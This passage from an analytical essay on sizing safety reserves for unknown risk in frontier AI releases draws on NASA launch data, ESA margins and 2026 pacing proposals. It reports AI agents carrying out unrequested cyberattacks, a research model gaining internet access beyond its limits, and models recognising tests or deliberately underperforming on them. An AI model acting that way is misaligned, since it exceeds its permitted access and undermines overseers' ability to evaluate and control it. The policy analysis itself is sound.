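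| Up to 9 | New, or scaled well beyond experience | Extreme | Cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical | Soyuz, first 75 flights |

The table comes largely from work for a system safety handbook that NASA (2014) published. The idea has lasted at the agency. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, include an appendix on estimating margins for unknown and underappreciated risk. Benjamin and colleagues offer their ratios as typical magnitudes and recommend using better data where it exists. (Why they multiply assessed risk instead of adding a fixed amount is a separate argument.)

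They also limit the ratios to cases where the assessed risk comes from a full-scope assessment and is consistent with results from similar systems that have been in use for a long time. The ratios don't apply if the analysts knowingly left out important sources of risk.

Frontier AI doesn't meet that condition, because no similar system has decades of operating experience. A frontier release built quickly in a competitive market looks most like the rows with ratios of 4 and 9. But if its risk assessment is closer to the 1982 shuttle estimate than to the model NASA had after Columbia, even a ratio of 9 could be much too low.

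### Delta and Atlas

The best evidence in the paper for novelty itself is a comparison of two American rockets. Atlas was a new design. Delta grew out of an earlier rocket called Thor, which failed on five of its ten flights in its first year. Delta's engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so by Delta's first flight Thor had already exposed most of the surprises. Delta then failed once in its first five launches, and Atlas failed three times. (One sentence in the paper calls Atlas the more reliable of the two at first, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

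The size of Delta's advantage is less clear. In their discussion of the launch data, Benjamin and colleagues find that Delta's total risk roughly equaled its known risk, a margin ratio of about 0. In their table, they give Delta a ratio of about 1 and don't explain the difference. With a target of 10 units, a ratio of 0 would require no reserve, while a ratio of 1 would require 5 units.

The higher figure seems more plausible. Delta's overall risk fell about as quickly during its early flights as that of the other rockets. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of that fall to engineers finding and fixing surprises, which would not have existed if Delta had had no unknown risk.

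Either figure supports a smaller reserve for an update to a familiar AI model than for a new one. However, Delta's unknown risk was low because engineers had fixed problems that Thor's failures exposed. An AI update can have the same advantage only if people have used the earlier model enough to find its problems and the developer has fixed them.

### New technology or haste?

Every row with a ratio of 2 or more involves new technology. The differences among the ratios of 2, 4 and 9 come mainly from time pressure, whether safety came before cost and schedule, and how open the management was. Only the Soyuz row also involves a higher degree of novelty, since it covers technology scaled "well beyond" what its builders understood.

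The clearest comparison is between the two versions of the shuttle, with the same technology and the same significant time pressure. The ratio is about 4 for the actual shuttle and about 2 for a hypothetical one with safety as the priority and more inclusive management. With a target of 10 units, the lower ratio would raise the highest acceptable assessed risk from 2 units to 3.3, with no change in the shuttle's novelty.

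No pair of rows isolates novelty in the same way. Atlas used newer technology than Delta, but its builders also worked faster, gave safety a lower priority and had more hierarchical management. Finding out how much of the gap was due to the technology would require a familiar design built in a rush, and the table doesn't have one.

Benjamin and colleagues lean towards haste as the main cause of unknown risk. In their conclusion they list several causes, including new technology, complexity and poor oversight, but single out the pressure to meet overly optimistic schedules and budgets. They also argue that thorough testing before the first flight can remove many of a new system's defects. In their view, reusing proven technology reduces unknown risk only when the other factors are badly handled. If that's right, a careful enough developer doesn't need a bigger reserve for a new model.

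Research on human error fits this view. One standard method for predicting mistakes treats available time as the most important influence, and multiplies the predicted error rate by five when people are constantly short of it. But it also uses factors of up to five for some effects of poor training, bad equipment and too many simultaneous goals, so it doesn't show that time pressure is uniquely harmful.

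The table therefore supports a reserve weighted by haste at least as well as one weighted by novelty. It can't show which is better, because it rests mainly on four launch vehicles and has about as many explanatory factors. Benjamin and colleagues had to judge why each vehicle had the ratio it did, and someone else might have blamed technology more.

Novelty and haste probably compound each other, because a new system has more hidden problems and a rushed team finds fewer of them before launch. A rule based on both could give a frontier release a ratio of 4 by default and reduce it to 2 if the developer had spent long enough on testing. This would reward developers for slowing down, which a reserve based only on novelty doesn't do. Outsiders could check some signs of haste, such as the number of weeks between the end of training and release, or how long independent testers had with the model.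 They would find it much harder to check whether managers put safety first.

### Spacecraft mass

Spacecraft engineers have many more observations of how estimates go wrong, at least for mass. ESA raises its equipment margins with novelty, from 5% to 20%, and adds a flat margin for the whole spacecraft.

That flat margin was 20% in 2012. In ESA's *Call for a Medium-Size and a Fast Mission Opportunity* (2021), it was 25% for mass and 30% for power, still added to the equipment margins. If the equipment margins were the same as in 2012, the total mass allowance would be 50% for a new part (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5) and about 31% for an off-the-shelf part. ESA's *Call for a Medium-size and a Fast mission opportunity* (2025) has its own technical annex, so the percentages may have changed again.

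The agency is also strict about what counts as familiar. Under the 2021 rules, a technology that has flown only in a different application and a less demanding environment can't score above 4 on a nine-level readiness scale, the level normally given to something that has worked only in a laboratory. A similar rule for AI would treat an old model as new if its developer gave it control of a power grid.

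Some of the margins depend on how well engineers have analysed the problem. In 2012, ESA required a 5% margin on the speed change needed for manoeuvres that engineers had calculated accurately, and a 100% margin for general orbit maintenance that they hadn't calculated in detail. Better analysis could therefore reduce the margin even if the spacecraft was just as novel.

Like a novelty-weighted reserve, these rules set larger margins for newer designs, but the margins vary much less than those in the NASA table. The total mass allowance rises from about 31% for an off-the-shelf part to 50% for a new one. In the NASA table, the margin on assessed risk rises from zero for a proven system to 900% for the most hastily built new one. Mass margins are good evidence that newer designs need more margin, but we can't use them to determine how much a catastrophic risk needs.

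MacKenzie and Burgess (2016), in *Satellite Mass Growth*, studied 21 contracts for US military and intelligence satellites. They started with 1,218 pieces of equipment and excluded 550, mostly because the early and final designs didn't correspond or the data were doubtful. Among the rest, the share of new design in a unit was the main driver of its mass growth between contract award and launch.

Mass growth also depended on the type of contract. By their estimates, a small electronics unit with an entirely new design gained 36% in mass on a follow-on contract, which the customer awarded without competition, and 69% on a new contract that companies had competed for. For structures and mechanisms, the figures were 46% and 89%. In most categories, mass growth was about twice as high on competed contracts, even though the units were equally new.

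MacKenzie and Burgess suggest two possible reasons. Companies on follow-on contracts had experience with similar hardware, which is a kind of familiarity, and they had less need to promise an unrealistically light design to win the work. An AI developer under pressure to release first has a similar reason to be optimistic about risk, so the reserve may need to depend on the developer's incentives as well as its technology.

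The study also covered 181 units that companies had planned to reuse with no new design. The companies eventually modified most of them, and most of the modified units gained mass. So if an AI developer gets a small reserve by calling a release incremental, somebody should check that description again when the model is finished.

### How unknown risk falls with use

If the reserve starts high for a new system, it also needs a rule for reducing it. Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk fell at a similar rate for Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the shuttle, and typically halved after about 40 flights. They treat this as roughly the rate at which unknown risk fell, because unknown risk made up most of the total in the early flights they studied.

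The next table applies that rate to a margin ratio that starts at 4, with a target of 10 units. It's an illustration, and it assumes that assessed risk stays the same while unknown risk halves every 40 flights:

m = 4 × (1/2)^(flights/40)

| Flights completed | Margin ratio | Reserve | Assessed risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

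The reserve shrinks more slowly than the ratio. After 80 flights, unknown risk has fallen by three-quarters, but the reserve is still half the target. The suggested ratio of 0 after 125 flights is slightly low by this calculation, which gives almost 0.5. The shuttle's ratio fell even more slowly, from about 4 before its 25th flight to about 2 before its 87th.

Risk from known causes fell at different rates in different programmes. According to the curves Benjamin and colleagues fitted, it halved in about 115 flights for the shuttle and about 770 for Soyuz. They suggest that NASA worked harder on known dangers because the shuttle always carried people. For unknown causes, all the programmes had the same policy of correcting each problem as soon as it appeared.

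Use alone therefore doesn't make a system safer. Somebody has to notice the problem and fix it without introducing another. A change in how NASA applied the shuttle's foam insulation, for example, raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%. Rocket engineers also learned from outright failures, and Atlas had ten in its first 19 flights. Nobody could accept ten AI catastrophes as a way to learn, so AI developers would have to rely on near misses and smaller incidents, which may be a poor guide to the worst outcomes.

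It's also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI model. A popular model can have more conversations in an hour than there have been rocket launches, but most are routine and test nothing dangerous. A ratio of 0 also requires that the risk has visibly levelled off, and this would be more useful than any count. A developer could track how often users and testers find new kinds of serious problems, and reduce the reserve only when these discoveries become rare.

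A more basic difficulty is that AI developers replace their models quickly. If a new model arrives every few months, the reserve would rise at each large jump and might never have time to come down. Defenders of a novelty-weighted reserve can reply that the reserve should then stay high, because people would never have time to understand the models.

### Safety buffers that tighten when AI advances quickly

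In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes "AI Safety Buffers" that tighten when capability rises quickly across the industry. The idea comes from banking rules that protect the financial system as a whole. The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally, which are often more capable than their public ones and face less regulation.

Mehta's buffers consist of testing, audits and restrictions on what a model may do. They can't replace U in the condition r + U ≤ T because they aren't amounts of probability and because Mehta sets no total risk target to take them from. The buffers are meant to reduce unknown risk, while a reserve only makes room for it. Testing can turn an unknown hazard into an assessed one, and restrictions can limit the damage from a hazard nobody has found.

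The size of the buffer depends on three scores. The main one is effective compute at risk, which estimates how much harm a model could do if it behaved badly:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used in training, a rough stand-in for capability. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many other systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1. The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access. The third measures how consistently the model stays safe when people try to trick it or give it unfamiliar tasks.

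Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent that an AI company uses internally. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its autonomy is 0.70, and its reach is 0.15. Multiplying these gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the company has been vague about which tools the agent can use, so Mehta takes the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier.

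The agent has also had too little independent testing. Experts have spent 1,680 hours testing it, but 1,200 of those hours came from the company's own staff and count for much less because those testers aren't independent. The weighted total is 588 hours, short of the required 1,000. The company must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an audit is complete, keep its users and tools at their current level, and pay for an independent evaluation.

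The rule about vague disclosure would also suit a probability reserve. If a company doesn't know or won't reveal how novel its model is, the decision-maker could use the highest plausible margin ratio. The company would then have a reason to share information, because disclosure could only reduce its reserve.

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to decide when buffers should tighten across the industry. It tracks how quickly the total ECAR of the most important AI companies has risen over a period of weeks to a few quarters, along with results from tests of dangerous capabilities and the rate of improvement on standard tasks. Regulators would have to respond to the index publicly but could use their own judgement about the buffers, as banking authorities do with the credit-to-GDP gap. The buffers would relax when progress slowed.

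An index like this measures haste more than novelty. If one company made a huge leap while the rest of the industry made no progress, the index might rise only a little. A minor update could also face tighter controls when every company was racing than it would in a quiet year. Mehta wants the buffers to dampen racing, which fits the evidence from NASA that time pressure makes unknown risk worse. But the index couldn't replace a measure of how far a particular model had jumped.

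The way Mehta defines autonomy and reach could also hide a surge. Both scores are relative to the industry's most autonomous or most widely connected system, which always gets a 1. Suppose the leading model becomes twice as autonomous and the others don't change. The leader's autonomy score stays at 1 and the others' autonomy scores fall by half, so total ECAR goes down unless training computation has risen enough to offset this. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and the capability tests might still reveal the surge. But an absolute scale would be safer for setting a reserve, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor builds a more dangerous one.

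Because the index covers the past several months, it could also leave the buffers too low just after a sudden leap. Mehta proposes adding forward-looking triggers, which tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger level that regulators announced in advance. A reserve could work the same way, with a base that changes slowly and an automatic increase when a test shows an unexpected ability. That increase would still depend on having a test for the ability, and the hazards a reserve is for are the least likely to have one.

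The paper contains no experiments, and its thresholds are only illustrations. Mehta discusses how companies might game the scores, and acknowledges that borrowed banking terms could give false assurance if the underlying measurements are weak. He proposes testing the system by running exercises, such as a simulated theft from an AI company, and measuring how quickly people respond. Those exercises could show whether warnings reach the right people in time, but not whether the buffers are large enough for hazards nobody has thought to simulate.

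## The case for limiting the jump instead of enlarging the reserve

A reserve allows for unknown risk but doesn't reduce it, and it can't be bigger than the target it comes from. If a new model brings more unknown risk than the decision-maker will accept from all sources together, even holding back the entire target is too little, and the only way to meet the target is not to build or use the model. The alternative is to limit the capability jump so that unknown risk never gets that large. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on AI progress in autumn 2026.

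### Where a growing reserve becomes a stop

Under the multiplicative rule, a high enough margin ratio would block every frontier release. The rule limits assessed risk to T/(1 + m), which never reaches zero, but no developer can show that a powerful model has an assessed risk of zero. Suppose the target is 10 units, as before, and the lowest figure analysts could defend for any frontier model is 0.5. The rule then blocks every frontier release once the ratio passes 19, because 10/(1 + 19) = 0.5. If the lowest defensible figure is 1 unit, the rule blocks them all above a ratio of 9, the top of NASA's range.

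To see what this means for the size of a jump, we need a link between m and J. The earlier example used a ratio of 0.25 for a jump of 1 and a ratio of 4 for a jump of 4. A straight line through those two points is m = 1.25J − 1, which makes the limit on assessed risk very simple:

r ≤ 10/(1.25J) = 8/J

| Capability jump | Margin ratio | Reserve needed at the limit | Assessed risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
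| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 | 19 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If analysts can always get assessed risk down to 0.5 units, releases stop at a jump of 16. But known hazards probably get worse as models become more capable too. If assessed risk is half a unit for each unit of jump, a jump of 4 has an assessed risk of 2 and only just passes. A jump of 5 has an assessed risk of 2.5 against a limit of 1.6, and fails. The stop therefore comes at 4 instead of 16. (Nobody has measured how the ratio rises with the jump, so the straight line is only an illustration.)

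A reserve that grows with the jump already limits the jump, but only once the model exists and staff may be using it. Whether it stops a jump also depends on estimates of m for jumps larger than anyone has experienced, where those estimates are worst. A limit set in advance avoids both problems, though someone still has to decide where to put it.

### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on the level of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal that followed from these figures. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements,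 and would not cross the first until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Later limits would work the same way.

Pachocki's reasoning is close to the case for an unknown-hazard reserve. He expects transformative new abilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, doesn't know what they will be, and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". Over the same range, he also expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse and models to get better at recognising tests. If he's right, risk assessments would become less reliable just as the unknown risk grew.

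He had already argued in September for slowing down. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until there were shared requirements that auditors, governments or international organisations could back.

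On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, discussed limits on AI capability in *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) describes their principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

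Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training.

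The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its practices, report incidents and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic committed only to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

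Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without enough human control), and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

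The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would give the government similar powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, the bill would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was then still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

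In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If that pace continued, the loss would fall as much in 18 months as it would have in more than ten years at the earlier rate.

A limit on the speed of AI progress doesn't by itself limit the size of each jump. Suppose a law allows 1 unit of progress a quarter. A company that releases a model every quarter makes jumps of 1, but a company that waits a year can make a single jump of 4 and stay within the law. The second company's model is the greater concern for an unknown-hazard reserve, so a speed limit would also need a maximum step between models. A limit on capability level avoids this problem at first because no model can exceed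 it, but it doesn't restrict how far a developer may jump once the limit is raised.

### Competition, checking and stored-up progress

The most common objection is that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to those that don't. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin reports that they want shared rules so that careful companies aren't left behind. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies that month, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it might be difficult to reach a consensus. Losing ground also matters for safety, because the total risk target covers every developer, and total risk could rise if a careful company holds back and a careless one takes its customers.

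Shared rules raise the question of who should write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A limit could protect the leader from competitors who would otherwise catch up. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits, though it isn't evidence against having them.

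Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic has begun working with them. By his account, a White House accord on AI advocated similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could also check a probability reserve, because they would see how the company arrived at its assessed risk. A limit on pretraining loss alone would be easier to inspect, but it would miss everything a model gains after pretraining, as thezvi (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates from models with public weights that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, though he isn't sure the result carries over to the leading companies' models.

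A less obvious problem is that research continues while a limit holds. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits on the models a company trains are an incomplete way to slow AI, because better algorithms keep accumulating. When the limit ends, the company can use them all at once. If methods improve by 1 unit a quarter behind a limit that lasts a year, the first model afterwards could be a jump of 4, the kind of large jump the limit was meant to prevent. Raising the limit in steps of 1, with time to operate each model before the next, could avoid this.

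Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power or required delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that ends with a milestone. Davidmanheim replies that the right first step is to stop all training until there are agreed rules. If both are right, the first limit could last for years, and companies would face growing pressure to declare that they had met the milestone.

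### What OpenAI did in practice

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times in 2026. The first pause came on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the cyberattacks by its agents and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources towards safety. The pause applied to only some training, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

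OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". The threshold acts as a capability limit for one known class of hazard, and OpenAI can go past it once it has the safeguards.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. Late in September the company also dropped a planned release, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

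These decisions show that a leading developer can pause and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence that it would obey a limit on jumps, because both pauses came only after an incident had revealed a hazard, and the second lasted only 11 days. Waiting for a new way to monitor models could take much longer, with no recent incident to justify the delay.

OpenAI then introduced more permanent checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

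OpenAI also wants checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" would make it hard to match those industries' rigour.

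That is a fairly direct admission that a jump weakens the argument that a model is safe. But a safety case has no reserve unless the reviewers ask for one. It can show that the company has dealt with every hazard it knows about and still leave no margin for unknown ones. Reviewers could require a wider margin for a bigger jump, for example by approving the model only when the evidence would still be good enough if the true risk were five times the assessed figure.

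### Hazards before release

The stages matter because a model can do harm before the public has access to it. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the one in the summer. More than two dozen sources described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some researchers wanted to stop training new models, while others thought companies could keep the best models for themselves and offer outsiders access through particular products.

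An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. A reserve that applies only at public release would therefore leave much of the risk uncovered. The condition r + U ≤ T could instead apply at all three of OpenAI's stages, with the jump at each stage measured from the last model that people had operated safely there. If several internal models had never been released, a new model might be an incremental step for the research team but a frontier step for the public.

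Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That risk is especially high at internal stages because outsiders usually can't see them, which is another argument for having evaluators inside the company.

### Widening exposure in stages

A limited release can reduce exposure to unknown hazards without limiting the model's capability. The developer starts with a small number of users so that hazards can emerge while few people are exposed, then widens access as it finds and fixes problems.

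A preview that produces no warning signs is strong evidence against common problems but very weak evidence against rare ones, which may include the worst. Suppose a hazard produces a warning sign in one of every 100,000 conversations. A preview with 300,000 conversations has a 95% chance of producing at least one sign, and a full release with 100 million would produce about 1,000. If the sign appears only once in 10 million conversations, the same preview has a 3% chance of producing it, but the full release would still produce about ten.

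Staging can also make it acceptable to release a model that would miss the risk target at full scale. The frontier release in the first example had 8 units of assessed risk and a margin ratio of 4, for a true risk of 40 units. If risk is proportional to use, a release at a quarter of full scale carries 10 units and just meets the target. The developer could look for unknown hazards during this limited release, and widen access only if the margin ratio had fallen far enough.

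But some risks aren't proportional to use. A single agent with access to the wrong network may be enough for loss of control, and the incidents at OpenAI happened without any public users. A preview may reveal little about misuse, because a company will probably give early access to customers it trusts, who are the least likely to attempt a cyberattack. Hazards that arise only when large numbers of agents interact would also stay hidden until the later stages. Staging is still worthwhile, since it costs less than a halt and finds real problems, but a decision-maker should reduce the reserve after a preview only for the kinds of hazard that the preview could have exposed.

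### Publishing the total, and stopping when it is too high

A more demanding proposal would make developers state how much unknown risk they think they are taking. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five AI companies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that a framework should estimate the total risk to society, including risk from pathways nobody has identified, and that a developer should halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. None of the five frameworks stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or had a process for estimating the total.

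They compare the task to crossing a minefield. Most frameworks are designed to avoid the mines that can be detected, and some include work on better detection. Very few address mines that nobody can detect yet, although mature industries assume they have probably missed something and plan for it.

One example from Collman and colleagues is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it didn't understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. They reply that a lack of understanding doesn't justify leaving it out, though a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would. Not understanding a risk is a reason to make the reserve larger.

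They also suggest asking how likely a company is to fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, and how likely it is to miss one in testing. The answers could help estimate unknown risk without starting from assessed risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has missed a dangerous ability, and a missed ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Unknown risk is then 1 in 10,000, or 10 units, which uses up the whole target. If a larger jump raises the chance of a miss to 50%, unknown risk is 50 units and no reserve can cover it.

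Collman and colleagues think that a larger jump would raise the risk from unknown hazards. Tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do, and a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on them. Tests are therefore hardest to trust after a large leap in capability, when developers most need them. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome of building artificial superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Even a 50% probability would be 50,000 units, so to anyone who accepts their judgement, it should not matter whether the reserve is 20% or 80% of the target.

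Amodei rejects that view. In his second essay he argues that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. The two sides disagree about how much unknown risk careful work can remove before a model is built, and the estimates that Collman and colleagues ask for would at least show how large that disagreement is.

Collman and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the numbers would be guesses. They say a company should publish its guess so that others can criticise it, then update it as understanding improves. But they think companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid honest estimates, so someone outside the company would have to make, or at least approve, the estimate of unknown risk.

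Their test for stopping also differs from a fixed target because it weighs risk against expected benefits. A company that expects enormous benefits could therefore justify far more than 10 units of risk, even though most of the people exposed to it would have no say in the decision.

### Limits and reserves as parts of one rule

Delay would postpone the benefits of more capable models. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Altman and Brockman point to faster scientific discovery and better defences against cyberattack. Holding back a model before training also prevents its developer from using it internally, which can be valuable. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

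A large reserve has much the same drawback, though, because it also blocks models. And smaller jumps only delay most of the benefits. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By that argument, extra time is most useful between jumps, when people have a new model to study and haven't yet built the next.

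Limits and reserves come from the same condition. True risk has to stay within the target, and unknown risk depends on the jump:

r + u(J) ≤ T

The condition works as a reserve when it is used to find the most assessed risk a model may have after a given jump. It can also be used as a limit, by solving for the largest jump a developer may make at a given assessed risk. With r = 2 and the straight line used earlier, the largest jump is 4.

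A combined rule could require a reserve for jumps within the range of experience and forbid larger ones, however low the assessed risk. In the example, a jump of 2 would need a reserve of 1.5 times assessed risk, a jump of 4 would need 4 times, and a developer couldn't train a model expected to make a larger jump. The limit matters most when tests find little risk. At a jump of 8, a rule based on the reserve alone would allow a model with 0.8 units of assessed risk, even though that figure comes from tests designed for much weaker models.

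Pachocki's milestone fits this rule too. A better way to monitor models might not change the assessed risk, but it would make people more likely to notice a hazard that the assessment missed. If better monitoring cut the margin ratio for a jump of 4 from 4 to 1, the room for assessed risk would rise from 2 units to 5, and the decision-maker could allow somewhat larger jumps.

A limit can't replace the reserve, because small jumps also carry unknown risk. Developers have to measure the jump from the last model that people have operated long enough to understand, not just from the last release. Because the limit applies before training, the developer has to predict the size of the jump, whereas the reserve can be set after somebody has tested the finished model.

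## Does unknown risk rise in proportion to assessed risk?

An additive reserve makes sense if unknown risk stays the same when a developer lowers assessed risk, and a multiplicative one if the two fall together. Which happens depends largely on how the developer lowers assessed risk.

### NASA's argument for a ratio

Benjamin and colleagues base their case for a ratio on what engineers do after an accident. The engineers find the cause, then change the design, the procedures or the management so that the accident can't happen again. These changes usually also protect against other accidents, including some that nobody has thought of, so work that lowers known risk lowers unknown risk too.

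After foam damage led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA began photographing each shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair serious damage before re-entry. The photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. After the Three Mile Island accident, engineers made control-room instruments clearer, which helps operators in many kinds of emergency.

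Benjamin and colleagues say that the argument holds only if the fixes are general. If NASA had only stopped the foam from coming loose, assessed risk would have fallen but orbital debris would have been as dangerous as before. Benjamin and colleagues give examples of general fixes but don't count how many fixes were general and how many were narrow.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, leave the question open. If the missing accidents have nothing in common with the known ones, there is no reason to expect their probability to rise with assessed risk. If known and missing accidents both depend mainly on how well an organisation manages safety, their probabilities should be closely correlated. Dezfuli also worked on the NASA margin ratios, so even a proponent of the ratio doesn't treat it as a law.

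### Evidence from reactors and rockets

Core melts have been 4 to 10 times as frequent as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the three accidents, Fukushima, to a known risk. One accident by the end of 2012 is close to the predicted rate, so the study may have been about right on the dangers it covered, with most of the error coming from those it left out.

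That supports having a reserve, but it can't show whether to add a fixed amount to the known risk or multiply it. Over the whole period, the excess was about 15 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. A fixed reserve of that size would have fitted the record as well as a margin ratio of 3. To tell the two rules apart, we need to compare systems whose known risks differ.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted risk curves to the launch data for the Soyuz family and the shuttle. The Soyuz curves start at a total risk of 72% per launch and a known risk of 7.3%, while the shuttle curves start at 13% and 2.2%. Soyuz therefore started with about three times the shuttle's known risk and six times its unknown risk, but its programme was also more rushed, which could explain much of the gap.

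Evidence from other industries also suggests that unknown risk rises roughly in proportion to known risk. In data on hydro-mechanical devices, early failure rates were up to 12 times those of mature devices. Benjamin and colleagues assume that better technology accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves total risk at six times known risk, a margin ratio of 5. The same method gives a ratio of about 2 for US Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles. A launch isn't equivalent to a year of running a reactor, but the known risk per launch of an early Soyuz was more than a thousand times the predicted risk per reactor-year, so no single absolute reserve could suit both. The ratios for all these systems lie between about 1 and 9.

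Within one programme, the Soyuz family of rockets, unknown risk fell much faster than assessed risk. After 80 flights, total risk had fallen by about three-quarters, but assessed risk by only about 7%. Scaling the reserve to assessed risk therefore seems reasonable for comparing very different new systems, but it's a poor guide to how unknown risk changes as one system develops.

### General and single-hazard safeguards in AI

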